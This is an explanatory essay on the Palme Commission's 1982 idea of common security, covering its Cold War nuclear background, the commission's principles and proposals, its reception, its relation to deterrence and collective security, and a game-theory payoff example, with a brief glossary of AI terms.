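# Common security from the Palme Commission to proposals for advanced AI

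## What danger was common security meant to answer?

Common security is the claim that states able to destroy each other can gain lasting security only by working with their adversaries. The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, usually called the Palme Commission after its chairman, the Swedish politician Olof Palme, made this claim in 1982. The commission worked at a low point in Cold War relations, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other as a functioning society and both were building more. Its claim is hard to understand without knowing how governments then thought about nuclear war and what happened in Europe between 1979 and 1982.

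### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after the other has struck first. The phrase grew out of "assured destruction", a term used by Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) defined it as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker after absorbing a surprise attack. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), and that 400 of these would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Most of the American missile submarines were at sea and hidden at any time, so no Soviet attack could destroy them all.

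The fear was of what McNamara called a first-strike capability, the power to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces in an opening blow so that it could not seriously reply. He did not think that the Soviet Union had this capability or could get it. He also thought that whether Moscow wanted it was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its own forces whatever the Soviet intentions were. Security, he said, depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". This is prudent advice for one state, but when two states follow it, each takes the other's precautions as evidence that it was right to assume the worst case.

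### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this trap the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence make its rival feel threatened and arm in turn. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the best-known treatment of the idea. The dilemma arises because most weapons that protect one country can also hurt another, and no higher authority can enforce promises between states. Even a government that trusts its rival today cannot know who will rule that country in ten years.

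Missile defence illustrates the mechanism well because a shield looks harmless. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. The system could not itself kill any Americans, but American officials saw it as a threat to their ability to retaliate, because a state with a good enough shield might strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Johnson could not convince him that such defences would only set off a race in offensive weapons, and McNamara then explained the expected chain of action and reaction to Kosygin at length.

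The purpose of another Soviet defensive network, the Tallinn system, was unclear, but American military chiefs cited it as proof of hostile intent and a reason to build an American defensive system. Analysts with better information later judged the Tallinn system weak and no major threat to America's ability to retaliate, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

The security dilemma explains a rivalry only where both sides would settle for safety, and this limits every proposal built on it. If one side wants to expand, reassuring it is dangerous. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, returned to the subject with Soviet archives partly open and did not find a clear case. In his reading, Stalin was almost impossible to reassure, and Stalin's successors thought that the advance of socialism was inevitable and that they had a duty to help it along.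 American leaders doubted that they could be safe beside a strong Soviet Union at all. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might have accepted mutual safety but no available arrangement would have made both feel safe.

Jervis thought that the arms competition fitted the simple model better, at least from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union gained the ability to retaliate after an American attack. From then on, he judged, fear of inferiority drove both governments more than hope of gain did. The armies in Europe were a similar case. He saw no reason to believe that Soviet leaders after 1950 seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack on the West, yet they kept a very large army in Europe, arranged for the offensive. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States added nuclear forces and options that in turn threatened the Soviet Union.

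Concern with relative gains, as well as fear, can block a bargain. A government may turn down a deal that would benefit both sides because its rival would benefit more. If a treaty saved one side ten billion dollars and the other twenty, both would be richer, but a government that scholars describe as concerned with relative gains would see itself as ten billion behind. Jervis found this habit strongest in the superpowers' contest for influence in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, where direct war between them was unlikely and each therefore had less reason to hold back. His 1978 article gives a much older example, a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: Britain builds, Russia builds, or both build and their advantages cancel out. He favoured building and did not mention the possibility that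 neither country might build.

### Arms control and verification

Arms control is the attempt by rivals to limit the number, type or placement of their weapons by agreement, without first settling their quarrel. It need not mean fewer weapons. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, capped launchers at roughly the levels the two sides had already reached or planned. One also restricted each side to two missile-defence sites. The superpowers thereby accepted that each would stay open to the other's retaliation, the point Johnson and McNamara had pressed on Kosygin five years before.

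The 1972 agreements did not cover missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile could in theory destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which revived the fear of a first strike. By the mid-1970s American land-based intercontinental missiles carried about 2,200 warheads. The Soviet Union, which first deployed a multiple-warhead missile in 1974, was by then adding about 500 warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The follow-on treaty of 1979, SALT II, limited these missiles only moderately.

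Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. In the SALT years this was done mainly with satellites, which could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Jervis argued in 1978 that the main driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated for a while can wait to see what its rival does instead of cheating first. Reliable verification gives a state some of that time, because it lets the state discover a violation before the military balance has changed.

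### Europe from 1979 to 1982

By the early 1970s the two superpowers had roughly equal long-range arsenals. This apparent success led to the quarrel that formed the background to the Palme Commission. West Europeans had mixed feelings about it, because the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), their alliance with the United States, relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons in their defence. Time magazine recounted that Helmut Schmidt had defended this "nuclear umbrella" in the West German parliament when the United States was far ahead. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, it was unclear whether an American president would still risk Chicago to defend Hamburg. Schmidt, by then chancellor, raised the military imbalance in Europe in a lecture in London in October 1977.

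The Soviet Union was then deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the mainland of the United States. On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 were cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. The ministers named the SS-20 as a chief reason, noting that it was more accurate and more mobile than earlier Soviet missiles and carried several warheads (NATO, 1979). They also offered Moscow negotiations and said they were willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment if the talks led to a concrete agreement (European Leadership Network, *The Demise of the INF Treaty*, 2019). The plan became known as the dual-track decision because it combined deployment with negotiation, and the ministers presented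 it as a way to avert an arms race.

Moscow saw the danger in the Pershing II missile. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) describes it as a devastating move against Soviet security, because it could reach its targets in under 15 minutes and the Soviet Union had no defence against it. Soviet officials and Western peace groups put the flight time at 5 to 8 minutes, NATO's experts at 15 to 20. West German diplomats worked out in 1983 that Soviet reconnaissance would confirm a launch only after about 10 minutes. Both figures were therefore defensible, because NATO counted from the launch and the Soviet side, in effect, from the moment it would know of the launch. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later compared the missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. In 1987 he signed the treaty that removed them.

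The Soviet deployment of SS-20 missiles alarmed Western Europe and led to a NATO deployment that alarmed the Soviet Union. Burr (2009) opens *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, a collection of American records, with a remark to this effect by the historian Raymond Garthoff, and counts NATO's decision among the causes of the collapse of détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the magazine of the US Air Force's supporters, Soviet leaders hoped that the SS-20 would intimidate Europeans and loosen their tie to the United States even without a war. If so, part of the contest was over influence, and better understanding alone would not have ended it.

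Other events made things worse. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed SALT II in June 1979, but the treaty still needed the US Senate's consent. In late December, about two weeks after the NATO meeting, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a vote. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, became president in January 1981 and raised military spending sharply. That same year the Soviet secret service, the KGB, began a large intelligence operation to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government.

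Talk of limited nuclear war frightened Europeans in particular. McNamara (1962) had proposed in his *"No Cities" Speech* that after a Soviet attack on NATO the United States should aim at military forces and spare civilians, but he soon played the idea down after the public began to fear that a war that seemed limited would be easier to start. In October 1981 Reagan told a group of newspaper editors that he could imagine the two sides using nuclear weapons against troops in the field without going on to all-out war. Those weapons would very probably have been used in Germany, and a war that Washington or Moscow could call limited would have left little of the country standing. According to Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, no country had a higher proportion of weapons of mass destruction on its soil than divided Germany.

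Protest grew quickly. The documents in the Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009) include the British historian E. P. Thompson's pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, from about February 1980, and the American researcher Randall Forsberg's April 1980 appeal for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop making and testing new weapons. In the autumn of 1981 crowds marched in Bonn, London, Rome and other cities. The Village Voice's *Annals of the Age of Reagan* counted the marches among the largest in Western Europe since the war, and reported that the marchers opposed the Soviet SS-20 as well as the American missiles, though with varying emphasis. By late 1982 Thompson's allies were also writing about small independent peace groups in Hungary and Moscow.

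### Palme and his commission

Olof Palme, a Social Democrat, was prime minister of Sweden from 1969 to 1976, led the opposition while the commission met, and returned to office in the autumn of 1982. Sweden belonged to neither alliance. Its scientists had studied how to build a nuclear weapon in the 1950s, and the government kept the option open until 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without such weapons. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) describes how Sweden then became one of the treaty's strongest supporters and a frequent mediator abroad. Palme mediated in the Iran-Iraq War. In April 1983 he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Sweden's prime minister*, that the great powers' search for invulnerability drove the arms race and led "to even greater insecurity".

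The commission that Palme gathered in 1980 had no mandate from any government. Its members included Cyrus Vance, who had been Carter's secretary of state until that spring; Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States; and Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat who had helped negotiate his country's treaties with Moscow and its neighbours in the 1970s. Scientists from East and West had met privately since the 1950s, but politicians of this rank seldom met to agree on a text. The superpowers discussed their nuclear weapons through official delegations, each under instructions and usually without their allies in the room, so West Germans had no seat at the talks on missiles that would be based in their country. Willy Brandt's commission on rich and poor countries, on which Palme had also served, was a model for his own but had no Soviet member.

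Arbatov was a private participant only in a limited sense, since he sat on the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party and could not have joined without his superiors' approval. His presence showed that Moscow was willing to talk, but also gave critics a reason to ask whose views he was expressing.

### Terms from the debate about AI

Some recent writers have applied the commission's claim to artificial intelligence (AI). In this discussion, advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond the level of the strongest current models, including possible systems that outperform people at most tasks. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on huge amounts of data until it performs well. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour rule by rule, which is one reason its makers cannot fully predict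 what it will do. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs a working system towards a harmful end.

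## What did the Palme Commission say?

The Palme Commission began work in September 1980 and adopted its report on 25 April 1982. Simon & Schuster published the American edition, *Common security* (1982), with a prologue by Cyrus Vance. A year later the United Nations circulated a French text, *Sécurité collective* (1983). The translation often uses "collective security" for "common security", although the two terms have different meanings. According to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a follow-up book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the report introduced a new term into the debate.

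The report lists 17 members. Besides Palme, Vance, Georgy Arbatov and Egon Bahr, they were Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Józef Cyrankiewicz of Poland, Jean-Marie Daillet of France, Robert Ford of Canada, Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, Haruki Mori of Japan, C. B. Muthamma of India, Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, David Owen of Britain, Shridath Ramphal of Guyana, Salim Salim of Tanzania, Soedjatmoko of Indonesia and Joop den Uyl of the Netherlands. Daillet stopped taking part in January 1982. Of the five declared nuclear powers, France had no participating member after that and China never had one, although the members wanted both countries to accept limits on their weapons.

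Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, told the UN General Assembly on 23 June that five of the commission's members had led states or governments and five more had been cabinet ministers. Few were experts on disarmament. He said they had asked what they had in common instead of trying to find out "who was guilty of what".

### The argument

The Palme Commission started from the claim that nobody can win a nuclear war, which it based partly on the size of the arsenals. It estimated that the world had 40,000 to 50,000 nuclear weapons, about 95 per cent of them American or Soviet. By American figures, long-range forces alone would carry 9,400 American and 8,000 Soviet warheads and bombs in 1982.

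These numbers rule out victory only in an all-out war. Strategists who thought that one side might prevail were considering a smaller war, in which both sides used a few weapons and then stopped. The commission's members replied that nobody could keep such a war small. In the passage that Palme read to the General Assembly, they wrote that the idea of a controlled nuclear war lasting days or months required "incredible assumptions about the rationality of decision makers under intense pressure". It also assumed that command systems, military discipline and ordinary government would keep working amid unprecedented destruction. They thought that planning for a limited war increased the danger, because each side would then buy weapons that it would be tempted to use first once it thought war was coming.

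No evidence can prove that a nuclear war would escalate, since two nuclear powers have never fought one. The commission's members wrote as if escalation were certain, but their argument requires only that no government can count on stopping in time. Reagan said in a radio address on 17 April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

The disagreement was about what followed from the claim that nobody can win a nuclear war. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war, and a threat to start a war that nobody can win is hard to believe. The claim was therefore more awkward for NATO than for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, which had offered to renounce first use. NATO had refused because it feared a massive conventional attack. The Palme Commission noted that nobody had yet proposed combining a no-first-use pledge with an agreed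 balance of conventional forces.

The commission then argued that no state can make itself safe by building more weapons. The members wrote that there was no effective defence against nuclear missiles and was unlikely to be one in the foreseeable future. A country that adds to its arsenal is as exposed to attack as before, and poorer. The members put world military spending at about $650 billion a year, more than a twentieth of the world's income, and cited research on 69 developing countries in the 1950s and 1960s. When military spending in those countries rose by one percentage point of national output, the share of investment fell on average by 0.23 points and that of agriculture by 0.18.

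Whether arms can protect a state depends on technology, which governments may hope to change. They can try to shoot missiles down, as Reagan proposed in March 1983 when he announced a large research programme on defences, or destroy them before launch. The Palme Commission acknowledged that Soviet multiple-warhead missiles could in theory destroy American missiles in their silos, and that the planned American MX missile could do the same to Soviet ones. But more than half of America's strategic warheads were on submarine missiles, which an attack on the silos could not destroy. The claim that arms could not protect a state was therefore sound for the superpowers in 1982.

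The argument from shared destruction does not hold for every pair of rivals, because states without nuclear weapons can sometimes win wars with losses they accept. Palme told the General Assembly that security in the Middle East, too, "must be common security", and that the wars of that spring would have "served little purpose". Yet nine days earlier Britain had recaptured the Falkland Islands by force. For conflicts like these, the commission's members argued instead that local wars can draw in the great powers, that they impoverish people, and that they seldom remove the cause of the quarrel.

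If a state cannot protect itself, its survival depends on what its rival does. The Commission described the security dilemma without using the name, including its worst case, in which one rival concludes that war is inevitable and that the balance will only get worse, and so attacks first.

A state that depends on a rival's restraint need not cooperate with the rival, because it can also obtain restraint by threats. The Commission's members objected to relying on threats because they thought deterrence would sooner or later fail, through a technical fault, a human error or a local conflict that spread. Over a long enough period this is a serious point, since a one per cent chance of failure each year comes to a nearly two in three chance over a century. But the members did not estimate the yearly risk or compare it with the risk that disarmament would go wrong. They also accepted deterrence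 as a "provisional expedient", and expected the nuclear powers to move to small, secure forces before giving up nuclear weapons altogether.

The Palme Commission concluded that adversaries must seek security together. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security*, an explanation of the idea by a federation of peace groups, describes this as "security with" instead of "security against" the other side. The commission's members argued that political rivals share at least one interest, survival, and must put keeping the peace before asserting their own beliefs. They did not expect East and West to become friends or settle their ideological quarrel.

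The Palme Commission is most open to criticism for declining to say who was responsible for the nuclear arms race. It granted that states arm mostly in self-defence but sometimes for advantage. Arbatov and Vance could hardly have signed the same text if it had assigned blame. But the answer matters a great deal, because reassurance is safe only with a rival that arms out of fear. As a safeguard, the members called for balanced agreements that each side could check, so that neither had to trust the other. They reasoned that a party would harm itself by breaking an agreement that served its own interests. This is a reasonable answer for missiles, but a weaker one for invasions such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which no arms treaty covered.

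### The six principles

The members drew six principles from this argument and asked all states to follow them.

| Principle | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| All nations have a legitimate right to security | Policies that depend on keeping a rival insecure, whatever its ideology |
| Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations | War for national ambitions and loose claims of self-defence, though not defence against a real attack |
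| National policies need restraint | Building up arms to gain an advantage, or negotiating without offering anything in return |
| Military superiority does not guarantee security | Trying to get ahead of the rival, where parity should be the aim |
| Common security requires cuts in arms and limits on their quality | Capping numbers while more dangerous new weapons replace old ones |
| Arms talks should stand apart from other political disputes | Delaying or offering talks in order to punish or reward a rival's conduct elsewhere |

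The rejection of superiority went against a common view in Washington. Reagan had campaigned on the claim that the United States had fallen behind. The members thought that the two nuclear forces were roughly equal overall but hard to compare. The Soviet Union had concentrated on land-based missiles, while the United States had spread its forces more evenly over land, sea and air, so each could point to a category in which it trailed. The two sides also introduced new weapons at different times, so the apparent leader depended on the year an analyst chose.

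The two sides' figures for Europe were further apart. Soviet officials counted about a thousand intermediate-range missiles and aircraft on each side, while Western governments saw an overwhelming Warsaw Pact lead. At the Vienna talks on conventional forces, the two alliances' counts of troops in Central Europe differed by about 150,000. The Palme Commission therefore called parity subjective as well as objective and said that it need not mean identical forces.

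Palme used this difficulty to argue that a government that accepts parity has committed itself to talks, since only the parties can define parity, and only by negotiating. That is true, but until the talks succeed, each side can keep arming towards its own version of parity and sincerely deny that it wants superiority. The principle gives the parties a subject for negotiation, but an outsider cannot use it to tell which side is overreaching.

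The fate of SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a recent example of linkage, the practice of tying arms talks to a rival's behaviour elsewhere. Palme told the General Assembly that arms negotiations "cannot be regarded as rewards for an adversary's good behavior". A limit on Soviet missiles makes Americans safer whatever Soviet troops are doing in Kabul, so a president who gives up the limit to punish Moscow also makes his own country less safe. The Palme Commission observed that both governments went on respecting the terms of SALT II although the treaty was not in force, which supports this reasoning.

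The members wrote that arms talks could not get far without wider political compromise, and that the two had to advance together. They objected to governments deliberately linking them. But governments cannot fully control the connection. A senator or voter who had watched the invasion of Afghanistan on television had reason to doubt a Soviet signature, and a treaty needs the support of such people. A government that gives up linkage also loses one of its few peaceful means of pressure. The members thought arms limits were valuable enough to justify that loss, and their argument depends on their being right about that value.

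### Nuclear and conventional forces

Palme divided the programme into steps that governments could carry out within two years and steps that would take up to five. He insisted that none of them required a government to give up its basic convictions.

The members wanted the superpowers to confirm the SALT II limits on long-range forces and then negotiate much deeper cuts, above all in the weapons that made each side fear a first strike. They also wanted to keep the 1972 treaty on missile defence. They supported the American-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and hoped for a level low enough for NATO to cancel its new ones. They thought British and French weapons should count in the balance too, which both governments resisted.

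The Palme Commission's proposals for Europe depended on an agreement about conventional forces. NATO had brought nuclear weapons to Europe to make up for what it saw as weaker conventional forces, so its members would not give them up while that weakness remained. In talks at Vienna, the two alliances had already agreed in principle to a ceiling of 900,000 men each in Central Europe, including no more than 700,000 ground troops. The Commission asked the foreign ministers to meet, settle the dispute over how many troops each side already had, and conclude a treaty before the end of 1982.

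### The dispute over the nuclear-free zone

The best-known proposal was a zone in Central Europe without battlefield nuclear weapons. These were artillery shells, mines and rockets with a range of up to about 150 kilometres. Each alliance had roughly 6,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, and a large share were battlefield weapons. Because they stood close to the border between the alliances, an advancing army could overrun them in the first days of a war. Commanders would press for permission to fire them before losing them, and political leaders might have to decide within hours whether to begin a nuclear war.

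The commission suggested a zone free of nuclear munitions, reaching, for example, 150 kilometres on each side of the border. It would begin in Central Europe and later extend along the whole line between the alliances. Within the zone, the agreement would also ban storage sites for nuclear munitions, preparations for nuclear mines and exercises that simulated nuclear operations. The many guns and rockets that could fire either conventional or nuclear rounds would stay under special rules. Each side could demand a limited number of inspections on the other's territory. The plan was part of the proposed agreement on conventional forces and was not meant to come before it.

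Arbatov disagreed in a footnote. He wrote that an army could quickly bring the munitions back, and that an agreement of such small military importance would be hard to negotiate and could create a false sense of safety. He preferred deeper measures, from radical cuts to a complete ban on all tactical and medium-range nuclear weapons, which he called a true zero option for Europe. He was criticizing Reagan, who had used "zero option" in November 1981 for his offer to cancel the new NATO missiles if Moscow scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles.

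Palme answered the same objections, without naming Arbatov, in his speech to the General Assembly. He said that if the zone had little military value, governments took little risk by accepting it. He agreed that armies could bring the weapons back, but said nobody moved nuclear weapons "as if they were sacks of potatoes". He defended the zone as a confidence-building measure, one that makes a rival's intentions easier to read without necessarily cutting its forces.

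Palme had the stronger argument on the zone's main purpose. On the first morning of a war, enemy troops could not capture a warhead stored 200 kilometres to the rear, and moving it forward would take hours in which leaders could think. Arbatov was right that the gain would be small. The zone could even become dangerous in a crisis, because trucks carrying warheads back towards the border would look like preparation for nuclear war. His alternative was more ambitious but also more convenient for Moscow, because it would have removed the weapons NATO meant to use to offset Soviet tanks. His footnote did not repeat the condition that conventional forces should first be brought into balance.

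Other members added reservations. The majority wanted nuclear states not to deploy very small nuclear weapons or neutron weapons, which kill mainly by radiation, because such weapons might seem more usable. Ford, Owen and Vance did not favour deploying neutron weapons then, but doubted that having them would make it easier for a leader to start a nuclear war. Den Uyl thought an overall nuclear balance was possible without strict parity in every category, and opposed new nuclear weapons in either alliance.

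Bahr wanted the most far-reaching changes in Europe. In a comment attached to the report, he proposed withdrawing all nuclear weapons from European states that did not own any, including both German states, and establishing a rough balance of conventional forces, while leaving both alliances in place. He later claimed the concept of common security as his own. The claim is plausible because his treaties of the 1970s rested on a similar idea, that West Germany could improve its position only by dealing with the government in Moscow. But the report presents the concept as the work of the whole Commission, and it made the name widely known.

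### Weapons in space, testing and verification

Both superpowers relied on satellites to warn them of missile launches, communicate with their forces and check that the other side was keeping its agreements. The United States said that the Soviet Union had been testing a working weapon against satellites since 1977. Soviet officials replied that the American space shuttle could serve as one. The danger was that one side might blind the other at the start of a crisis, or that fear of this might lead either side to act early. The two governments had held talks on a ban from 1977 to 1979. The Palme Commission wanted them to resume the talks, stop tests of such weapons first, and then ban their deployment and dismantle the existing systems.

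The Commission emphasized tests because research on new weapons is scattered over many laboratories, and no outsider can monitor it all. The work becomes visible when engineers assemble a complete prototype and try it out. The Commission therefore regarded testing as the best point at which to limit the development of new weapons, and pointed to four earlier agreements that had done so, among them the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. For the same reason, it asked for a complete ban on nuclear tests, with seismic stations and inspections to detect cheating.

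The commission wrote that perfect verification was impossible and that insisting on it would only prevent agreements. It said that the deeper a treaty cut into existing arsenals, the more detailed the checks should be. Satellites would be enough for some treaties, while others would need automatic instruments on the other side's territory or visits by inspectors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* reported on 2 June 1982 that some members had become hopeful after talks with Soviet officials, who seemed readier to provide data and agree on ways of checking. The zone, the proposed ban on chemical weapons and the test ban all needed a degree of Soviet openness that the members expected but could not yet prove.

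### The United Nations

The members also wanted to restore some of the UN's original role in preventing wars. Their plan applied to border disputes and other threats to territory among developing countries, where nearly all the wars since 1945 had taken place. When one party warned of a conflict, the Secretary-General would send a fact-finding mission. Military observers could follow if at least one party consented and the Security Council approved. The Council could then send troops at the request of one side and station them on that side's territory before any fighting began.

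The plan depended on a "concordat" among the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto its decisions. They would promise to support such operations, or at least not to vote against them. To make this promise easier to keep, the UN would stop an invasion without judging who was right about the border. Member states would train standby forces, and automatic contributions would pay for them.

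Palme thought the chances of a concordat "rather good", since the great powers would no longer feel obliged to enter distant conflicts if they could expect their rivals to stay out. But the plan needed the same cooperation whose absence had paralysed the Security Council. The members knew this and left out disputes involving NATO or Warsaw Pact countries, because including them would have delayed any agreement. This exclusion was hard to reconcile with Palme's statement in the same speech that the world could not have one set of rules for rich countries and another for poor ones. Under the plan, UN troops might stand between two African states but not between the Soviet Union and a Warsaw Pact neighbour.

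The commission also linked military spending to poverty. It calculated that a ten per cent cut in the nuclear powers' military spending would more than double the aid and other finance going to the 31 least developed countries. It added that governments would probably not transfer money so mechanically.

### The first reception

The report came out at a favourable moment. The UN's second special session on disarmament opened in June 1982, and Palme used his speech at the session to thank the peace movements for reviving idle negotiations. The Christian Science Monitor led with the commission members' claim that a breakthrough in nuclear arms reductions was possible by the end of 1983. Instead, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

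The report conflicted with the Reagan administration's plans. The administration had opened new talks on strategic weapons in June 1982, which Palme welcomed, but it was also building up American forces and did not share the view that the two sides were already equal. In July it decided not to resume the test-ban negotiations that the Commission's members had called urgent. The report was only partly a response to Reagan, although the International Peace Bureau describes it as an answer to his policy of military superiority and limited nuclear war. The Commission started work two months before his election, and its members at first saw saving SALT II as their most pressing task.

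The Soviet government responded more warmly to the battlefield zone than Arbatov's footnote might suggest. In December 1982, after Palme returned to office, his government asked the states concerned for their views on the zone. The Soviet Union supported it and proposed a wider one, while the United States and its main allies declined. NATO governments had a military reason, because they counted on battlefield nuclear weapons to stop an attack by larger conventional forces. The commission's members had answered this worry by linking the zone to conventional parity, and Palme had complained in June that people discussing the zone overlooked that link.

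Common security found its most committed supporters on the West European left. After losing power in October 1982, the West German Social Democrats, with Bahr as a leading voice, made it a central part of their security policy. The UN General Assembly asked in December 1982 that the report go to the Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states. The Secretary-General passed it on in April 1983 with a note that the United Nations took no responsibility for its contents.

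## How does common security differ from deterrence and collective security?

The Palme Commission wanted common security to eventually replace deterrence. Writers also speak of collective, cooperative and comprehensive security. *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies*, a survey of the field, groups these three with common security as proposals for states to pursue security together. The names are easy to confuse, but the doctrines differ in how they are meant to protect a state and from whom.

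### Deterrence and three other doctrines

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Disruption*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, defines deterrence as dissuading an adversary from an action by raising its costs and risks. A government that relies on deterrence tries to make its rival afraid to attack, while one that follows common security also tries to make its rival feel safe as long as it does not attack, because of the security dilemma. In SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1984), Emma Rothschild, a British historian on SIPRI's governing board, compared the difference to dentistry, where preventing tooth decay is not the same as deterring bacteria. Threats can dissuade a government that is considering a nuclear attack, but they do little to prevent the accidents and local conflicts that worried the Palme Commission.

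Supporters of common security disagree about how much deterrence it leaves in place. The Danish peace researcher Bjørn Møller (1996), in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*, argued that nobody can abolish deterrence, because nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. For nuclear powers, he took common security to mean stable mutual deterrence with as few weapons as possible, in which each side avoids threatening the other's ability to retaliate. On this reading, common security conflicts only with deterrence that depends on being able to fight and win a nuclear war. Others want to go further. Robert Green, a retired British naval commander quoted in *Security Choices*, from the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa, proposes that states first replace nuclear deterrence with conventional deterrence, and later adopt forces that threaten nobody.

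Under collective security, members renounce force among themselves and jointly defend any member that is attacked. Writers disagree about whether the attacker is an outsider or a member. In *Promoting Security*, the Commission on Global Governance, an international panel of the 1990s, wrote of attacks by "external forces". Rittberger, Zangl and Staisch (2006), in *International Organization*, place the aggressor among the members and call an alliance against outsiders "collective defence". Their usage is clearer because it distinguishes the United Nations, whose members promise to act against an aggressor among themselves, from NATO.

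Under collective security, members must decide who the aggressor is and act together against it. Common security requires no such verdict, and the rivals themselves practise it. It was meant for the one case that collective security cannot handle, because no coalition can safely punish a state that can destroy its members. The UN's Cold War record illustrates this. With both superpowers able to veto its decisions, the Security Council imposed binding non-military sanctions only on Rhodesia and South Africa, by the count of Rittberger and colleagues. The UN Charter also provided for members to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement, but no member ever concluded one.

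Cooperative security became a common term in the 1990s. It usually means that states try to keep threats from forming, through standing institutions, openness about their forces and agreed limits on them. Møller treats it as roughly a synonym for common security. But common security starts from a rivalry in which each side could destroy the other, while states with no particular enemy can practise cooperative security. Common security also does not strictly need permanent institutions, although Møller thought it would benefit from them.

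Comprehensive security widens the mainly military idea of security. Some writers use the term for protection against economic and environmental dangers, while *Promoting Security* associates it with openness, gradual disarmament and the demobilization of armies. The Palme Commission also cared about poverty, but its central claim kept the traditional goal of safety from attack and changed only the method of achieving it.

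### An example with payoffs

A numerical example shows how common security differs from ordinary military competition. Suppose two states must each choose whether to restrain their arms or build more, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and its rival faces the same numbers. The figures are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| This state's choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival builds |
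|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Build, if superiority pays | 5 | 2 |
| Build, if the Palme Commission was right | 3 | 2 |

If a state prefers superiority to mutual restraint, it does better by building no matter what its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint gains by building.

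The Palme Commission's members in effect disputed the 5, though they did not use such numbers. They argued that a lead in arms does not last, because the rival responds, and that the danger of war grows for both sides. On this view, a side that builds alone gains a brief advantage followed by a more dangerous race, an outcome valued at 3 in the table. With that value, building is the better choice only if the rival builds too.

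A government's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to show restraint. Call this probability *p*. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as building when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so when *p* is at least one half. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent expects 3.1 from restraint and 2.7 from building, so it shows restraint. At 40 per cent it expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from building, so it builds.

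Neither government has to be generous for this to work. The Palme Commission, in a passage that Møller quotes, wrote of a "selfish recognition" that states can attain security only by common action. But both states may still end up building, because if each expects the other to build, neither can improve its position by stopping alone. Even if both want the better outcome, their doubts about each other can keep them in the worse one for decades.

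This is why supporters of common security emphasize reassurance. When a state announces its military exercises in advance or moves its tanks back from a border, it gives its rival reason to raise its estimate of *p*. Such steps would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where that estimate doesn't affect the rival's choice.

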